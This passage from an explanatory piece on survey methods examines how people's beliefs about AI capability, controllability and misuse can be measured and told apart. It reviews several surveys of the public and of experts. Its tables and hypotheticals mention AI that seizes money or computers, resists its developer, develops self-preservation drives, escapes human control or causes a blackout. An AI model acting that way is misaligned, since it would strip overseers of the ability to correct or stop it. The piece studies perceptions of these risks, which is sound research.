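| AI can do most month-long software projects | 50% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
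| A developer spends over $5 million disabling an AI that has seized money or computers | 10% | 30% | 3.7% |
| Criminals use AI to kill 1,000 people | 10% | 15% | 5.3% |

Hana thinks better software is quite likely, but it would barely change her estimate. An AI that resisted its developer would raise her estimate almost fivefold, and a massacre would more than double it. Someone else with the same total of 6.3% might have the last two rows swapped, and would need different evidence to become less worried.

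## Checking whether respondents hold the three beliefs separately

Hana gave separate answers about capability, control and misuse, and the arithmetic treated them as separate beliefs. But someone who simply dislikes AI may give a gloomy answer to every question, even if the survey carefully separates the topics. Splitting that person's risk estimate into parts would produce precise figures for beliefs they don't hold. Researchers can check for this problem in the survey data if the survey asks at least two questions about each belief.

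### How closely the answers go together

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they move in perfect step). Suppose 1,000 people answer two questions about each belief, scored so that higher numbers mean more capable AI, more trouble controlling it or more misuse. These are the average correlations between the questions:

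| | Capability | Control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Control | | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Misuse | | | 0.62 |

The two capability questions agree with each other far better than with the rest, so they measure something of their own. The control questions agree with the misuse questions almost as well as with each other, which is a bad sign. It is worse than it looks, because guesses and careless answers weaken every correlation. To allow for this, a researcher can divide the correlation between two beliefs by the square root of the product of the correlations within them. For control and misuse this gives

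0.60 / √(0.65 × 0.62) ≈ 0.95

compared with 0.32 for capability and control. On these figures, people's answers about misuse add almost nothing to what they have already said about control.

Factor analysis applies the same idea to all the questions at once. It looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations. If the factors are unrelated, a question's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If a single feeling about AI explained all the correlations, two questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A researcher can compare such predictions with the real correlations, then see whether two or three factors fit much better. In the example, two would probably be enough, one for capability and one for control and misuse together. As with wording experiments, it is best to state the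 expected result in advance.

### Many worries in one score

Published surveys often combine different worries into one score. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes, including faked election material, phone scams, losing a satisfying job, conscious robots, and kindergarten children who prefer robot kittens to people. The researchers averaged the eight answers and reported an alpha of 0.87. Alpha is a common measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions are related, and researchers usually consider 0.87 good.

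A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure one thing. For *k* equally variable questions with an average correlation of r̄, the formula is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

so eight questions reach 0.87 with an average correlation of only about 0.46. Now suppose that four questions are about control and four about misuse, with correlations of 0.8 within each set and 0.2 between the sets. Anyone would call these two separate beliefs, yet the average over all 28 pairs is again 0.46 and alpha is again 0.87.

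Palm and colleagues found that more religious people were slightly more concerned, by 0.08 points for each step on a seven-point scale of religiosity. The merged score is an average, so it can't show whether these respondents fear conscious robots or fraud.

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) has a similar index, with an alpha of 0.83 among 1,850 respondents. One of its five statements is about losing control over our lives and another is about parties manipulating voters, so a high score could come from beliefs about control or about misuse. The other three cover job losses, existential threats and military escalation.

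Factor analysis can detect a general attitude when there is one. Palm and colleagues also asked whether AI's effect on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life would be negative or positive. A single factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation in these five answers. People who expected AI to be good for healthcare mostly expected it to be good for education too. The format may have contributed to this pattern, since all five questions had the same seven-point scale and a respondent in a hurry can choose the same number each time.

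### Whether each belief predicts something of its own

Two beliefs can correlate strongly and still lead people to want different policies, such as more alignment research or tighter restrictions on access to powerful models. A survey can ask about both policies, then use regression to estimate how strongly each belief predicts support for each policy, holding the other two beliefs constant. If beliefs about controllability predict support for research and beliefs about misuse predict support for restrictions, respondents are probably distinguishing between the two beliefs.

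This check gets harder as the beliefs become more strongly correlated, because fewer respondents differ on one belief but not the other. When two predictors correlate at 0.6, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect is about 25% larger than if they were uncorrelated. At 0.95 it is more than three times as large, and even a sizeable survey may be too small to separate the two effects.

Bullock and colleagues used this approach in their study of trust and support for slowing or banning AI development. They added trust to the model before perceived risk to see whether risk explained anything that trust did not, and they checked whether the predictors overlapped too much. But they took one of their four risk statements from public debate about extreme dangers and adapted the other three from an index of worry about climate change. Such a measure can show that worry matters in addition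 to trust, but not which of the three beliefs it comes from.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested a chain of influences. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who were finishing an AI course, most of whom worked in technical jobs. They used a structural equation model, which combines factor analysis with several regressions. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a program estimates the strength of each arrow and how well the diagram reproduces the correlations in the data.

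In their diagram, how much people thought AI would benefit them and society depended on their age, income and other background characteristics, and on four cultural values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Background, values and perceived benefit all influenced whether people wanted AI to be used, carefully managed and regulated by the government.

The researchers tested a set of arrows by removing it and refitting the model. The full model explained 47% of the variation in support for using AI, 24% for careful management and 20% for government regulation. Without the arrows from cultural values, it explained 46% for use, but only 9% for management and 8% for regulation. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for use but was a much weaker predictor of support for management or regulation.

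Older and more conservative respondents were less keen on AI and less keen on the government regulating it, while people with higher incomes and people in cities favoured both. The students supported using AI far more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and they also supported careful management slightly more. These results are good evidence that attitudes to AI are more than one general feeling, because if people were simply for or against AI, those who disliked its use should have wanted the most regulation.

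The model can't prove the direction of its causal arrows. Somebody may support AI because they expect benefits, or notice the benefits because they already support it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram with different arrows could fit the data equally well, and that the case for theirs is mainly theoretical. The model also leaves out the three beliefs, although its measure of scepticism about technology may capture one of them. One statement in that measure was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to a controllability belief. Another was about companies putting profits first. The arrow from scepticism to support for AI could reflect either concern.

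### Nine statements put to 111 AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes the clearest claim that AI experts' beliefs form distinct groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly people with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

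Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers, and turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the statements, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last column shows what each statement measures.

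| Statement, shortened | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | Capability and overall judgement |
| 2. Some AIs, now or in future, may deserve moral concern | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | None of these |
| 3. Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | Capability |
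| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | Control (AI's aims) |
| 5. People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | Overall judgement |
| 6. We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | Control |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | Control (AI's aims) |
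| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | Overall judgement (of safety work) |
| 9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | Overall judgement |

Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, and found two clusters. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view thought that AIs will lack goals of their own, that people overstate the risks and that we can always turn AIs off (statements 4, 5 and 6). They tended to want AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expected self-preservation drives and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (statements 7 and 9).

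Field calls these two worldviews, but the wording of the statements may have produced the division. Agreeing with statement 4, 5 or 6 expresses a relaxed view, and agreeing with 7 or 9 expresses a worried one. Suppose experts varied only on a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most in the middle. Relaxed experts would agree with the first set and worried experts with the second, so statements would correlate positively within each set and negatively between them. A diagram that links only positive correlations would then show two clusters, even though the experts were not divided into two camps.

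Some statements also overlap in meaning. Anyone who agrees that future AIs will have no drives of their own can hardly agree that they will develop a drive for self-preservation. Statements 5 and 9 both have respondents judge "catastrophic risks". A tendency to agree with every statement could strengthen the correlations within each set, but it is probably not the main explanation. It should also have made the statement about moral concern correlate with the others, and that correlation was weak.

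The differences between professions only partly fit the clusters' names. Judging from Field's percentages and averages, only seven or eight safety researchers answered these questions. With seven people, an average can easily be off by 0.4 or 0.5 points. Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.6 points on turning AIs off and by 1.7 on whether people overstate the risks, which is too much to be chance. On the two statements about AI's aims, which should best distinguish a tool from an agent, they differed by only 0.5 and 0.4. So these safety researchers were much less confident that people could stop AI, but not clearly more likely to expect it to have drives of its own.

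Neither cluster includes a statement about capability. The statement most purely about capability, which concerns existing methods, was not among those with the strongest correlations, so these experts may well have separated capability from control. None of the nine statements is about misuse. One respondent wrote in a free-text answer that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Someone with this view might agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, and so appear to believe that AI is a controllable tool.

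Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, or had only heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. This may partly be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers read about it for work. When Field gave respondents short texts to read, including one on alignment by Stuart Russell, their views barely changed, though this is a weak test of whether years of reading would change them.

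A researcher who wants to know whether experts form separate camps has to group people as well as statements. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) groups the US public using latent class analysis, which sorts respondents by their pattern of answers across many questions. A simpler check with Field's data would be to leave out the safety researchers and see whether the clusters still appear among the academics. If they don't, the clusters mostly reflect a difference between a few people from one fellowship and everyone else.

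### Rating 71 scenarios in four ways

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, separated the judgements that Field's statements combine. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71, about AI in ten years' time. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be negative or positive overall. The researchers dropped a question about risk to society from the analysis because the answers correlated so strongly with ratings of personal risk.

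On a scale from −100 to 100, experts found the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 compared with 13), less risky (19 and 35), more useful (15 and −5) and less negative (−4 and −20). These are the correlations between people's average ratings:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and overall value | 0.39 | 0.04 |
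| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Risk and overall value | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| Benefit and overall value | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The public's ratings of risk, benefit and overall value seem to reflect a single attitude. Risk and benefit together explained 82% of the variation in the public's ratings of overall value, but only 55% in the experts'. Benefit had about twice as much weight as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts. The public's ratings of likelihood were largely separate from the other three, which suggests that people can say what they expect to happen without just saying what they would like. Experts either did this less well or had good reasons to expect the useful developments to succeed.

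The averages for single scenarios show where the two groups disagree:

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Overall value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | −4 / −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| supervises our private life | 61 / 56 | 65 / 67 | −67 / −51 |
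| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that experts and the public disliked uncontrollable AI about equally, but the public thought it much more likely. A question about worry would have mixed these two judgements. The groups roughly agreed about both the likelihood and the risk of surveillance, and both saw severe danger in criminals misusing AI. The public was therefore more pessimistic than the experts about control but not noticeably so about misuse, which would be odd if one general feeling explained the whole gap.

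Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a gap between the groups has a standard error of roughly 14 points. The 42-point gap on control is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 24-point gap on intelligence could be.

Both groups rated AI that destroys humanity as much less risky than AI that supervises people's private lives. These ratings would make no sense if "risk" meant how bad the event would be. Many respondents must have given human extinction a lower rating because they thought it unlikely, so the risk question partly repeated the likelihood question.

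*Charting the AI perception gap*, a peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared in April 2026, but most of the answers date from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. They are a better guide to how these judgements relate to each other than to how likely people now think the scenarios are.

### When one feeling colours every answer

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like it. Someone who likes AI will therefore tend to call it both useful and safe. Brauner and colleagues point out that a powerful AI system could be both very beneficial and very risky, but judgements of risk and benefit correlated negatively in both of their groups, as in earlier research on other technologies.

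In a survey of the three beliefs, the heuristic would probably make answers about control and misuse more correlated, since fear of the machines and distrust of AI's operators are both unfavourable. Its effect on answers about capability is harder to predict, because one person who dislikes AI may call it overhyped and another may call it frighteningly powerful.

But a strong correlation doesn't prove that a feeling produced it. Part of the −0.64 correlation between risk and benefit may come from which scenarios people were given. Someone who drew several about AI destroying humanity or deciding about people's deaths had good reason to report high risk and little benefit. A researcher could check this by subtracting each scenario's average from its ratings and recalculating the correlation. Beliefs can also support each other, since doubting that developers can make AI refuse dangerous requests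 is a sensible reason to expect both accidents and crime.

An experiment can distinguish these explanations better than any correlation. A designer could show a random half of the sample a true report about AI helping to find a new medicine, with no information about control or crime. If that group gives lower probabilities of losing control of AI than the other half, liking for AI has affected their judgement about control. A different group could read about a test in which engineers shut down a misbehaving system. If their answers about control change but their answers about criminals stay the same, respondents are treating control and misuse as separate matters, even if the two correlate at 0.6.

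An easier check is to add a question about a danger unrelated to AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* compares people's views of AI with their concerns about driving safety where they live because, according to one theory, worries about different hazards rise and fall together with a person's wider outlook. If fear of runaway AI correlates as strongly with fear of speeding drivers as with fear of AI-assisted crime, much of what the survey measures is probably a general tendency to worry.

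### Whether experts and the public read a question alike

A gap between experts and the public means little if the two groups understood the question differently. Suppose an AI researcher and a nurse are equally confident that people can shut a model down. The researcher may still call it "out of control" because nobody can predict its exact output, while the nurse may take the phrase to mean a robot that can't be stopped.

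When a survey has several questions about each belief, a researcher can run the factor analysis separately for each group. The same questions should load on the same factors in both groups, with similar loadings. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found this for their four cultural values, which suggests that the values mean much the same to the students as to the public. They measured support for using AI with a single question, so they couldn't test it this way.

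Before comparing averages, a researcher should also check that experts and members of the public who hold the same belief give the same answer to each question, because similar loadings don't guarantee this. The researcher can match experts with members of the public who gave the same answers to the other questions about control. If the matched experts are still much more likely to call AI "out of control", they are using the phrase differently, and that question should not count towards the gap between the groups.

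Differences between the German and English wording may also explain some of the gap between the public's and the experts' answers. Brauner and colleagues gave the public a German questionnaire and the experts an English one, although 77 of the 119 experts were from Germany. They could have measured the effect of language by giving a random half of the German-speaking experts the German version.

The researchers also found that experts' ratings varied more between scenarios than the public's, and took this as a sign of more nuanced views. Some of the extra variation must be noise, because an average of about 25 experts varies more by chance than an average of about 230 members of the public. A fair comparison would calculate the public's averages from random groups of 119 people. There may also be a real difference, since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the same pattern across six uses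 of AI, and all 425 of their students rated every use.

Survey designers can also ask experts and the public whether anyone has lost control of the AI in a few short cases, such as the stolen model that obeys the thieves, or a program that causes a blackout before engineers switch it off. If most experts answer no to the first case and most of the public answer yes, a general question about "losing control of AI" will produce a gap between the two groups' answers even where they expect the same events.
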